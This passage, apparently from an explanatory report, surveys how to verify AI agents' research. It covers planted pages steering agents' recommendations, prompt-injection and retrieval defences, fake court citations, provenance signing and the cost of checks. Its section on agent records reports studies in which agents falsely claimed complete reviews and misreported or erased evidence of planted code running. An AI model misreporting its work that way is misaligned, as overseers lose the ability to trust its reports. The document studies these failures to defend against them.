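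Without verification, the models seemed to rely on how many detectors agreed. When they adopted a false label, 95% of their explanations cited that number. A single wrong detector rarely led them to adopt a false label, however high its confidence, but it often led them to abstain. They also abstained when nobody had tampered with anything. On 300 such records where the detectors disagreed, Llama abstained 63% of the time, although simple statistical methods labeled at least 99% of the records correctly.

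Zhang then made the independent check unreliable by mislabelling 5% to 30% of its reference examples, which lowered the check's own accuracy to between 90% and 59%, depending on the amount of mislabelling. When no detectors were corrupted, verification did about as badly as the check alone, because the check could overrule four correct detectors. Using the check as a fifth voter kept accuracy at 98% or higher. But when three detectors were corrupted, a language model with verification was right 81% to 52% of the time, compared with 27% to 7% when the check was a fifth voter.

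The better design therefore depends on how often the tools fail. Suppose each case has either no corrupted detectors or three. Verification then beats the extra vote if three detectors are corrupted in more than about 13% of cases with the least noisy check, or more than about 46% with the noisiest.

Zhang concludes that verification moves trust from the tools to the check. An operator then has to measure the check's accuracy and protect it from tampering. In the clinic's case, a manufacturer's manual is a good check against a false review, but a poor one if the manufacturer exaggerates.

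The experiment used laboratory traffic from 2017. Its models had at most 14 billion parameters, and larger ones might do better. The simulated attacker didn't adapt to the defence. An attacker who could alter the traffic itself might mislead both the detectors and the raw-data comparison.

### Changing what the agent compares

A planner is harder to check this way, because there may be no raw data showing which criteria a buyer should care about. Luo and colleagues studied this problem with a research agent and a closed collection of artificial web pages. The pages covered 20 types of product from invented brands, with one clearly best product of each type.

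Without planted pages, the agent recommended the best product in every run. When three planted pages praised an inferior product, it became the top recommendation in none of the runs on well-covered topics and 6% of the runs on thinly covered ones. When the three pages instead promoted an invented criterion on which the inferior product led, it became the top recommendation in 16% of runs on well-covered topics and 28% on thinly covered ones.

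DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash mentioned the invented criterion in every report but recommended the inferior product in only 2.5% to 7.5% of them, so a model can evidently mention a criterion without basing its ranking on it. Qwen3.8-Flash recommended the inferior product in 22.5% to 47.5% of its reports.

Luo and colleagues tested four defences, mainly on these two models. The percentages below combine both models and both kinds of topic.

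| Defence | Inferior product recommended, with planted pages | Best product recommended, with planted pages | Best product recommended, without planted pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 73.1% | 100% |
| Detecting hidden instructions | 20.0% | 73.1% | 100% |
| Keeping searches close to the original question | 20.0% | 75.0% | 100% |
| Telling the agent to verify sources | 8.8% | 66.2% | 86.2% |
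| Provenance tags | 15.0% | 78.1% | 100% |

Restricting the searches failed partly because a search for the invented criterion looked much like a sensible follow-up. The restriction blocked only 39% of searches for that criterion, along with 9% of normal searches. The planted pages also often appeared in the first round of results, before there were any follow-up searches to block.

The instruction to verify made the agent more cautious about everything. With planted pages present, it gave no top recommendation in 22.5% of runs. When it did give one, it was right about 85% of the time, compared with roughly 73% without the instruction. This could suit a clinic that can ask a technician when the agent abstains, but not someone who needs an answer every time.

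*Provenance tags* are labels that record how the agent came to look for a page. If the agent searches for a concept that only one website has mentioned, the software tags the pages found through that search. It then instructs the agent not to base its conclusion on criteria that only tagged pages support. This makes sense because pages found by searching for one site's idea will naturally mention that idea. But only 21% of the runs with planted pages triggered a tag. The software also counted websites rather than owners, so one person with two sites could get around it. When a second planted website mentioned the criterion, the tags barely reduced the rate of bad recommendations, from 18.8% to 17.5%.

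A simpler safeguard might be to show the user any criterion that wasn't in the original request and the source that proposed it. The clinic could then decide whether the criterion matters. Luo and colleagues didn't test this, and their small artificial web can't show how often commercial agents would fail.

### Why filters for hidden instructions miss false data

Many defences for AI agents address *prompt injection*, in which a page contains text that the AI may follow as a command. These defences mark outside text as data, train the model to ignore commands in it, or scan it for suspicious sentences. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, a detector removed every page that contained commands without removing any honest pages. It flagged none of the pages that promoted an invented criterion, because they contained no commands.

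A research agent is supposed to use text such as "This battery stores 700 watt-hours." That sentence could be true of one battery and false of another, so a filter can't judge it from the wording alone and has to compare the claim with other evidence.

Another type of defence fixes the agent's plan before it reads anything untrusted. This can stop a web page from making the agent send an email or delete a file. A research agent, however, has to change its plan in response to what it reads, so Luo and colleagues conclude that such defences can protect its actions outside the research but not the direction of the research.

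False data can also lead an agent to take harmful actions, even when the data contains no commands. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports such vulnerabilities in browser agents such as Claude in Chrome and coding agents such as Codex and Gemini CLI. It attributes them to a failure to separate trusted from untrusted data. Separating the two limits what an outsider can alter, but it doesn't correct information that was already false when the agent received it.

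### Answering from each page separately

A false page can do less damage if it can't affect how the model reads the other pages. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu et al., 2024) introduces a system called RobustRAG that uses this principle. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers from documents that a search returns. RobustRAG has the model answer the question from each page separately, and a program then combines the answers.

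For multiple-choice questions, the program takes a vote. Each false page controls one vote, so false pages can't change the result if the honest pages favor one answer by a margin larger than the number of false pages:

$$\text{votes for the leader}-\text{votes for the runner-up}>\text{number of false pages}.$$

If nine honest pages split 6 to 3 between two answers, one false page can only narrow the vote to 6 to 4, so the majority answer still wins. But three false pages can turn a 5 to 2 split among seven honest pages into a 5 to 5 tie, so the majority answer is not guaranteed to win.

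A user doesn't know which pages are honest, but can apply the same margin to the final vote. If the leading answer is ahead by more than the number of false pages, it would still lead after removing them, whichever pages they are. But the user has to assume a maximum number of false pages, and the honest pages could also be mistaken.

Written answers are harder to combine, because a simple program would count "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as different answers. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per page, and has the model write a final answer from the common keywords.

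With one false page out of ten, the guarantee covered 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of short-answer ones. No wording of the false page could have made the final answer to a covered question wrong. When the researchers tried two types of attack on the short-answer questions, the system answered 51% to 72% correctly, which is higher than the guaranteed share because the guarantee assumes the worst possible attack. The guaranteed share fell to zero when five of the ten pages were false. *RAGSentinel* (2026), a later paper on a similar method, describes RobustRAG's proof as covering accurate answers in general, but the proof covers only questions on which the honest pages agree strongly enough.

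RobustRAG also works less well when no single page contains the answer. The clinic, for example, needs the battery's capacity from one page and the refrigerator's power use from another. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones, but they didn't test this. The guarantee also doesn't cover research in which one page determines the next search.

Later systems keep more of the original text. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also has the model answer from each page separately, but uses those answers only to choose pages. A program keeps the largest group of pages whose answers don't contradict each other. If two groups are the same size, the program prefers the one that ranked higher in the search. The model then reads the chosen pages in full.

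If the program could detect contradictions perfectly, this method would remove every false page as long as fewer than half were false. With imperfect detection, the theorem holds only if at most one page in five is false. Even then, it guarantees only that the chance of keeping a false page approaches zero as the number of pages grows, so it offers limited assurance for a search that returns ten.

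Shen and colleagues consider search rankings useful because search companies have spent decades fighting manipulation, but Xiang and colleagues don't rely on them because attackers can manipulate them. The experiments with small edits to popular forum pages support Xiang's caution, since an edited page keeps its ranking.

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, compare groups of pages. Their system represents the meaning of each group as a list of numbers and looks for a cluster that contains more than half of the groups. For $K$ pages, $\varepsilon$ of them false, and groups of $n$ pages, the condition is

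$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n}>\frac12\binom{K}{n},$$

which means that most groups must contain no false page. With ten pages in groups of two, the condition holds for two false pages (28 of 45 groups are clean) but fails for three (21 of 45). In one test with a fifth of the pages false, the system was right 71% of the time and gave the attacker's answer 1% of the time. The guarantee limits how far the false pages can shift the combined meaning, which isn't the same as guaranteeing a correct answer.

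All three methods need enough honest pages with the right information, so none of them would help in a data void like the one around Instamart's phone number.

### Limiting what each verifier sees

A verifier with the same information as the writer may overlook the same gaps. Waites's system gives two verifiers different information:

- The Composer drafts a document from a set of sources.
- The Corroborator reads the draft and the sources, and rejects claims that the sources don't support.
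- The Critic reads the draft and the assignment but can't open the sources. It judges whether the draft is clear, complete and coherent.

Waites keeps the sources from the Critic because a reviewer who knows that evidence exists may not notice that the draft fails to explain it. The software enforces this by giving the Critic no function for opening the sources. An instruction not to look would be weaker, since a model might ignore it.

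In one case, the assignment was to summarize a literature review, but the source was only a search transcript with titles, authors and snippets. The Composer's first draft invented themes, and the Corroborator rejected it. A later draft listed the papers accurately, but the Critic gave it 28 out of 100 because it didn't do what the assignment asked. In the next draft, the Composer refused to invent a summary and offered four alternatives, and the Critic gave it 85.

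Across 474 projects, the Corroborator rejected 52% of the documents it reviewed. Random verdicts could also produce this nearly even split, which Waites regards as a sign that the Corroborator was distinguishing good documents from bad ones. Nobody independently measured how often its verdicts were right. The average 79% improvement in quality is also uncertain, because the Critic gave the scores. Waites acknowledges that there was no controlled comparison with other designs, that all the agents used Claude 4.5 models, and that nobody tried to deceive the system.

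A planted source would probably pass both verifiers. The Corroborator would find that it supports the claim, and the Critic couldn't open it. To catch it, the system would need another verifier that receives the claim without the original sources and has to find its own evidence.

Zhang's study provides some experimental support for withholding information. In a pilot, Zhang showed a model a combined probability calculated from the detectors' verdicts. When three detectors were corrupted, the model followed them on nearly every record. The probability came from the same corrupted verdicts, although it looked like new evidence.

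Giving agents different roles seems to do little by itself. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of organizing groups of mostly small models that discuss a question. Assigning explicit roles had no detectable effect on how often the groups failed, and increasing the group from three agents to seven didn't significantly reduce failures. Access to documents reduced the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that required several facts. These results don't contradict Waites, whose verifiers differ in what they can read as well as in their roles, but they suggest that access to evidence matters more than the division of labor.

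Groups also often failed to use correct information they already had. In 94.9% of the failed discussions, the agents missed or mishandled a chance to correct themselves. Pitre and colleagues recommend preserving minority answers and checking the evidence before the group settles on a conclusion. In the clinic's case, the lead agent should see that one sub-agent found 500 watt-hours and another found 700, even if 700 appears more often.

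### Records of what the agent did

An agent's final report may describe work it didn't do. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running on 12 models by asking them to review sets of documents or code, then comparing each report with the record of the agent's tool use. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent or a sub-agent.

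The agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, although every set of files was small enough for the models to read in full. The report was misleading in 80.4% of the incomplete runs. About two-thirds of the misleading reports claimed a complete review, and the rest didn't mention the missed files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

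In a separate test, agents covered more files when they were required to use sub-agents, but most of the incomplete reviews were still misleading. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation for Claude Opus 5 that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". These tasks involved files rather than web pages, but the same comparison could show whether a research agent opened the pages it cites.

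Agents also misreport harmful events. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) examined cases in which a planted file replaced part of the software an agent was using. Among the runs in which the planted code executed, only 13 final reports mentioned the problem, and three of those said the code had not run. Independent logs recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions in those three runs. Some agents had also deleted or overwritten the file that showed what had happened, so inspecting the folder afterward could have been misleading.

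*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) distinguishes an agent's plan, its report, and the log of its tool calls. The agent writes the plan and the report itself. The log is better evidence if separate software writes it and the agent can't change it.

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that records an agent's commands and tool calls in a folder the agent can read but not modify. A program then compares this record with the agent's account. In one case, the agent reported searching in the Montreal region, but its tool call had specified Ashburn. The agent may have fabricated an action that appears only in its account, and may have hidden one that appears only in the record.

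It also matters who writes each log. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes a constructed case in which a company says a person approves every email its agent sends externally. The agent's log contains a confirmation for one email, but the separate server that issues approvals has no approval for it. If the server's log is complete, that one email proves the company's statement false. Proving the statement true is harder, because an auditor must know that the records include every email and check each one. If a necessary record is missing, the claim is undecidable under Zhao's method.

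Many systems protect logs with a *hash chain*, in which each entry includes a short code calculated from the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. But someone who controls the whole log may be able to recalculate every code, so Zhao recommends that another party hold a copy of a recent code. Even an unaltered chain can't reveal an action that nobody recorded. An auditor looking for omissions needs a second record from a point that every action must pass through.

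For a research agent, a check could be placed in the service that fetches web pages. If the service logs every fetch and a cited page isn't in the log, the agent didn't open that page during the run. If the page is there and says, for example, that a battery stores 700 watt-hours, the log can prove that the agent fetched that figure, but confirming the battery's capacity takes a manual or a measurement.

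## How do newsrooms, courts and other institutions check AI output?

Logs and saved pages help only if somebody looks at them. Institutions usually make a particular person responsible for this, but they differ in what that person checks the output against and in who is likely to notice a missed error.

| Institution | Who has to check | What they check against | Who might catch a missed error |
|---|---|---|---|
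| Newsroom | The reporter, then an editor | People, documents and recordings | Readers and rivals, after publication |
| Court | Whoever signs the filing | Published judgments and laws | The other side and the judge |
| Intelligence agency | The analyst | The original reports behind a summary | A second analyst |

Courts have an advantage in checking AI output because the other side's lawyers gain by finding a mistake. Nobody in a newsroom has that incentive before publication, and most outsiders can't check intelligence reports because they are secret.

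### Newsrooms and the two-source rule

Under the traditional two-source rule, a reporter needs two sources for a claim before publishing it, unless a named person or a document supports it. Newsrooms apply this custom differently. The BBC's editorial guidelines discourage relying on a single source, while the Associated Press generally wants more than one when the sources are anonymous. The rule protects readers only if the two sources are independent, so it fails in cases of circular reporting, where both sources got the claim from the same place.

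An AI answer does not count as either of the two sources needed to confirm a claim. The AP's 2023 standards require its journalists to treat anything a generative AI tool produces as unvetted source material. If the answer cites two articles, the reporter has two leads to follow, but both articles may be based on the same press release.

These policies can fail when material comes from outside the newsroom. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* ran a summer reading list of 15 books, 10 of which did not exist. A freelance writer had used AI to compile the list without checking it, and a syndication company supplied it to newspapers in a ready-made supplement, which the *Sun-Times* newsroom did not review. Searching a library catalog would have exposed the problem within minutes, but everyone who handled the list seems to have assumed that someone else had checked it.

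### Counting invented cases in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI made up, mostly citations of cases that never existed. He had found 2,334 such decisions by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

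The database mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It leaves out filings where nobody noticed the invented material or the court never mentioned it. Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. To find the true rate, someone would have to check a random sample of filings.

The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. He largely credits better AI models and tools.

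Some of the decline may come from delays in finding cases. If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, 944 of the 2,334 cases date from before 2026. But in the last days of 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at an estimated 712. More than 200 older cases must therefore have entered the database later, and the recent quarters will probably grow too. Late additions could erase much of the drop from 462 to 376.

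Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 confirmed and suspected cases in October.

### Five missing cases in a housing claim

The High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025) shows how several people can miss an invented citation. A man had sued a London council for temporary housing. His barrister's written argument cited five cases that did not exist. One had a real reference number, but it belonged to a case about a charity's property taxes, so checking only that the number existed would not have revealed the error.

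The council's solicitor couldn't find the five cases and wrote to tell the man's lawyers, Haringey Law Centre. A paralegal and a solicitor there both asked the barrister for copies, which she never sent. After a second letter from the council, the barrister drafted a reply that dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". The law centre's solicitor told the paralegal to change "I" and "me" to "we" and send it.

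A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each. The barrister denied using AI for her research but later said she might have unknowingly relied on AI summaries in search results. The High Court concluded that she had either deliberately cited fake cases or used AI and untruthfully denied it. It referred her and the solicitor to their regulators.

The law centre was a charity with few staff and many cases, and it did not normally check barristers' citations. The judges accepted that the centre was overstretched but held that lawyers who rely on other people's research must still check it against an authoritative source, such as the National Archives' database of judgments.

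The same ruling covered a second case, in which a man was claiming £89.4 million from a Qatari bank. His solicitor had relied on legal research by the client, who said he had used AI tools among other sources. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist, and many of the others did not support the argument. One invented decision was attributed to the judge who was considering the application.

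The High Court also rejected a tribunal's suggestion that users could reduce the danger by telling an AI tool not to answer when it is unsure. The judges thought the critical safeguard was checking the output against an authoritative source.

### Making the signer responsible

Some courts first responded by requiring people to disclose that they had used AI. Florida has replaced its local disclosure rules with a statewide duty to cite accurately. The Supreme Court of Florida (2026), in *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*, requires everyone who signs a filing, including people without lawyers, to state that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The duty took effect on 15 June 2026, and penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

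Florida's rule seems better than disclosure alone, because a judge who knows that a lawyer used AI still doesn't know whether any citation is wrong. The rule also covers mistakes people make without AI, and judges don't have to work out which tool produced an error.

English courts may treat AI use in arguments differently from AI use in evidence. The Civil Justice Council's February consultation, *The Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), proposed no further rules for statements of case, which set out each side's position, as long as a named lawyer takes professional responsibility for them. By October the council was recommending that people declare any use of AI in preparing witness statements and expert reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026).

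The difference makes sense because anyone can look up a case, but often only the witness knows what they saw. If an AI tool changes "I think the car was blue" to "the car was blue", nobody can detect the change by checking public records.

A signer also needs to know which check catches which mistake. Hicks, who works for the nonprofit Free Law Project, divides them as follows.

| Mistake | What can catch it |
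|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Looking it up in a database of real cases |
| The case exists but does not support the point | Reading it carefully |
| A later court has overturned it | A citator, a service that tracks what later courts did with a case |
| The argument hurts the client | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

Software can do the first check with little effort. Free Law Project's tool compares citations with more than 18 million in its database. The other checks take more time and skill, but AI can also make errors that only they would catch.

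Even authoritative sources can take in false material. In 2023 a New York judge penalized two lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, and attached one of the fake cases to his decision as an example. The main commercial legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, at first copied the full text of that fake case, with links that led to more fake cases. Both companies removed the text within days, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). They now put a warning on decisions that discuss invented citations and try not to link those citations.

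### Grading the source and the information separately

Intelligence analysts often use the Admiralty code, which British naval intelligence developed around the time of the Second World War. NATO countries and some police forces still use versions of it. Each report gets a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the information's credibility.

| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
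|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Analyst cannot judge | 6 | Analyst cannot judge |

Analysts grade the source and the information separately because a good source can pass on a bad rumor (B4), and a habitual liar can say something that other evidence confirms (E1). In practice, one grade tends to influence the other, so pairs of similar grades, such as B2, are very common. The code gives little protection against a patient deceiver, who can earn an A with years of accurate but harmless reports before telling one important lie.

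An analyst should give the reliability letter to the source behind an AI summary rather than to the summary, because the assistant did not observe the event. For example, Meta AI attributed the story about Ukrainian soldiers in France to *Le Point*. An analyst who accepted this attribution might grade the story B2, with the B for an established magazine and the 2 for a plausible story. After tracing the story to the fake video, the analyst should grade the source E and, unless other evidence turned up, the information 6.

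The summary can also misstate a good source, so it makes sense to record, beside the two grades, whether a person has compared the summary with the original. Two AI summaries of the same report do not justify a grade of 1, because neither independently confirms the report.

Little research has examined how well AI systems verify intelligence. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies of AI in open-source intelligence (intelligence drawn from publicly or commercially available information) and related fields. Most of the work was on collecting and analyzing information, with much less on verification.

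More than twenty of the studies listed invented content as a concern, but only one measured how often a complete open-source intelligence system produced it. The rate was 4%, under favorable conditions that other researchers can't reproduce. None of the studies of AI agents included deceivers. Palmieri and colleagues conclude that AI should help collect and sort material while human analysts stay responsible for verification. That is reasonable given the limited evidence, though their review doesn't show that analysts would catch more errors than a well-designed automated check.

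### Two verifiers and a way to settle disagreements

*A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense*, by Emeksiz, Khatiwala and colleagues (2026), contains a verification procedure that other institutions could copy. The researchers studied which public sources give warning of cyberattacks on services such as power grids and hospitals. They collected 54 confirmed attacks, 12 comparison cases in which a serious weakness became public but nobody reported harm from it, and 185 possible signals, such as a government alert or a malware sample.

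Two verifiers independently reviewed each of the resulting 251 records. They used written criteria for linking a signal to an attack, such as a shared software flaw, malware family or attacker. A similar topic was not enough. If the verifiers disagreed, the team settled the conflict by the strength of the evidence or discussed it as a group.

| Outcome | Records |
|---|---|
| Both verifiers approved | 195 |
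| Both rejected | 17 |
| Hard conflict, settled on the strength of the evidence | 21 |
| Soft conflict | 9 |
| Mixed outcome, for the whole team to discuss | 9 |

The verifiers initially agreed on 212 of the 251 records, or 84.5%. Because most records were good, agreement would have been high even by chance. Two people who each approved 85% of records at random would agree about 75% of the time. The 39 disagreements were perhaps the most useful result, since they showed the team which records to check more closely.

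While preparing the data for publication, the team also found that the Internet Archive had failed to save a copy of the web page for 51 records. One reviewer rechecked them, confirmed 21 of the addresses, replaced 24 with more authoritative ones, retried 2 and removed 4. Because only one person made them, these decisions had less protection against error than the original reviews. The researchers used AI to find candidates and help check links, but did not rely on it for the final verification of any record.

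The comparison cases show that a source can be reliable without helping to predict attacks. The National Vulnerability Database, a respected US government catalog of software flaws, had relevant entries for 11 of the 54 attacks and 11 of the 12 comparison cases, so an entry there is no sign that an attack is coming. Alerts from US-CERT, the government's cyber emergency team, appeared for 15 of the attacks and none of the comparison cases. With only 12 comparison cases, though, the actual false-alarm rate for those alerts could be as high as about 22%.

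### What archives and signatures prove

A web archive preserves evidence that might otherwise disappear. When a user submits an address, the archive fetches the page and stores a copy with the date and time. Anyone can later open the copy and check a quotation against it. The copy shows what the archive received at that moment, which may differ from what an AI agent received and may be false even if the two match.

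Archives can also fail in less obvious ways than the 51 missing copies. Many websites block them. Some saved pages load pictures or code from other websites when opened, and researchers showed in 2017 that whoever controls those sites can sometimes change how the saved page looks. An institution that may need to defend a claim later should save its own copy of a page on the day it reads it.

Signed provenance works on the file itself. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group that Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. Its signed records are known as *Content Credentials*. For a photograph, the process is as follows:

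1. The camera calculates a hash of the image, a short code that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the image.
2. It writes a record containing the hash and details such as the device and the time.
3. It signs the record with a secret key. A certificate links that key to the camera's manufacturer.
4. An editing program that supports the standard can add a second signed record, which lists the changes and refers to the first.
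5. A viewer's software recalculates the hash, tests the signature with a matching public key, and checks that the certificate comes from an issuer it trusts.

If every test passes, the viewer knows which key signed the file and that the file has not changed since. The picture may still not show what its caption claims. The camera will sign a photograph of a staged scene or a screen just as it would any other.

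A viewer can infer little from missing credentials, because most files have never had any. But if a publisher such as *Le Point* signed every video it released, an unsigned video with its logo would be suspicious.

By late 2025, Leica, Sony and Nikon offered cameras that could sign photographs, Google's Pixel 10 phones signed every picture from their built-in camera app, and OpenAI attached credentials to images and videos from its generators. But credentials often disappear when someone uploads a file. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* posted an AI-generated video with credentials on eight social media platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any sign that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the video's description.

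Signing can also fail in the camera itself. In September 2025 a photographer found that a Nikon camera could put a valid signature on a picture that another camera had taken. Nikon suspended the service and revoked its certificates, so honest photographers lost their credentials too.

### When a check is worth its cost

Nobody can check everything. Let $p$ be the chance that an answer is wrong, $c$ the chance that a check catches the error, $L$ the loss from using a wrong answer and $K$ the cost of checking. Without a check, the expected loss is $pL$. With one, it is $K+p(1-c)L$, because some errors still get through. The check is worth doing when the second figure is smaller, which simplifies to

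$$p\,c\,L>K.$$

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a legal document contains an invented case. A check would catch it 80% of the time, the loss would be £2,000 (what the barrister and the law centre each had to pay in *Ayinde*), and the check costs £30 of someone's time. The expected saving is

$$0.05\times0.80\times£2{,}000=£80,$$

so the firm should check. It would stop being worthwhile only if the chance of error fell below about 1.9%.

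That calculation counts only the firm's own loss. The council in *Ayinde* also spent time searching for cases that didn't exist, and judges also lose time this way. A lawyer who ignores these losses will check too little. Penalties help by making the person who could have checked bear more of the damage.

False alarms raise the cost of checking. If a check wrongly flags a share $f$ of correct answers, and each false alarm costs $F$, the condition becomes

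$$p\,c\,L>K+(1-p)fF.$$

If 10% of correct outputs trigger a false alarm and each false alarm costs £200, false alarms add £19, which brings the total cost of the check to £49. The check is still worth doing. If each false alarm costs £600, perhaps because the firm misses a deadline, the total is £87, and the firm would do better without this check.

A motivated deceiver changes the figures more. Suppose an AI assistant finds a supplier's bank details for a £2,000 payment, and there is a 20% chance that a criminal planted them. Opening the cited page costs £30 but catches only 10% of fakes, because the criminal wrote the page. This check saves an expected £40, slightly more than it costs, but leaves an expected loss of £360. Calling the supplier on a number from an old contract might cost £60 and catch 70% of fakes, which would save an expected £280 and leave an expected loss of £120. The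 higher risk is therefore a better reason to use a different kind of check than to repeat the cheaper one.

Deceivers can also adapt to a fixed rule. If a company checks only payments above £1,000, criminals will ask for £900. Random checks of smaller payments make the rule harder to evade. Suppose a criminal gains £900 from a successful fraud and loses £3,600 if caught, and each check catches 70% of frauds. The fraud stops being profitable on average once the company checks about 29% of small payments ($900/(0.7\times4{,}500)$). But random checks would do little to deter someone who plants false pages anonymously, because they may lose nothing if caught.

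Sharing the results can make checking cheaper. Liu and colleagues propose recording what people have validated and who validated it, so that later users can build on their work. If ten people shared the £30 legal check, each would pay £3, and the check would be worthwhile even if the chance of error were only 0.2%. But any mistake the checker made would affect all ten.

### Can a reviewer really answer for an AI's work?

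There are good reasons to require a person to answer for claims that could make someone lose their home or freedom. A court can question that person, and a regulator can stop them from practicing. Being answerable also gives the person a reason to be careful, and a fine on a software company might not have the same effect. If nobody has to answer for a claim, everyone involved can assume that somebody else checked it, as seems to have happened with the reading list.

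The objection is that an overworked reviewer will approve whatever arrives. Someone with eight hours to review 20 reports of 30 claims each has 48 seconds per claim. If a real check takes five minutes, they can check 96 of the 600 claims, or 16%. Their signature on all 20 reports would suggest far more checking than they had done, and they would take the blame for errors they had no time to find. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone".

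A recent English case gives the objection some support. In April 2026 a senior prosecutor decided to continue the prosecution of a child, and her written record cited a nonexistent case three times. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026). The child's lawyers discovered the error after the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) disclosed the record in October.

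The judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error did not affect the outcome. They did not say how the citation got into the record (Rose, 2026, *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*). *The Guardian* understood that it came from an AI answer in a web search. The CPS responded that its rules already require a person to check AI results, according to a Ukrainian report on the case, *Прецедент, якого не існує* (Закон і Бізнес, 2026).

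Nobody has published how much time the second prosecutor had or whether the job included checking citations. But the case shows that a senior person can approve work containing a basic error, and that an opponent with a reason to look may find it. The High Court had already concluded in 2025 that guidance was not enough on its own.

The objection therefore justifies limiting what each reviewer signs for, but not removing the reviewer. Florida's wording helps because it names two things to check, whereas a general duty of "human oversight" leaves the task undefined. The reviewer also needs access to the original sources, enough time and the authority to refuse. If there is time for only 96 checks, the reviewer can check the claims where an error would do the most damage and mark the rest as unchecked.

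An institution can also measure how often its reviewers catch errors. Airport security software does this by occasionally adding a fake weapon to an X-ray image and recording whether the screener notices. A newsroom or law firm could put known false claims into its review queue and remove them before releasing any documents. If reviewers caught eight out of ten in a quiet week but only three out of ten in a busy one, the institution would know that they needed fewer documents to review. It would also have a measured value of $c$ to use when deciding which checks are worth doing.
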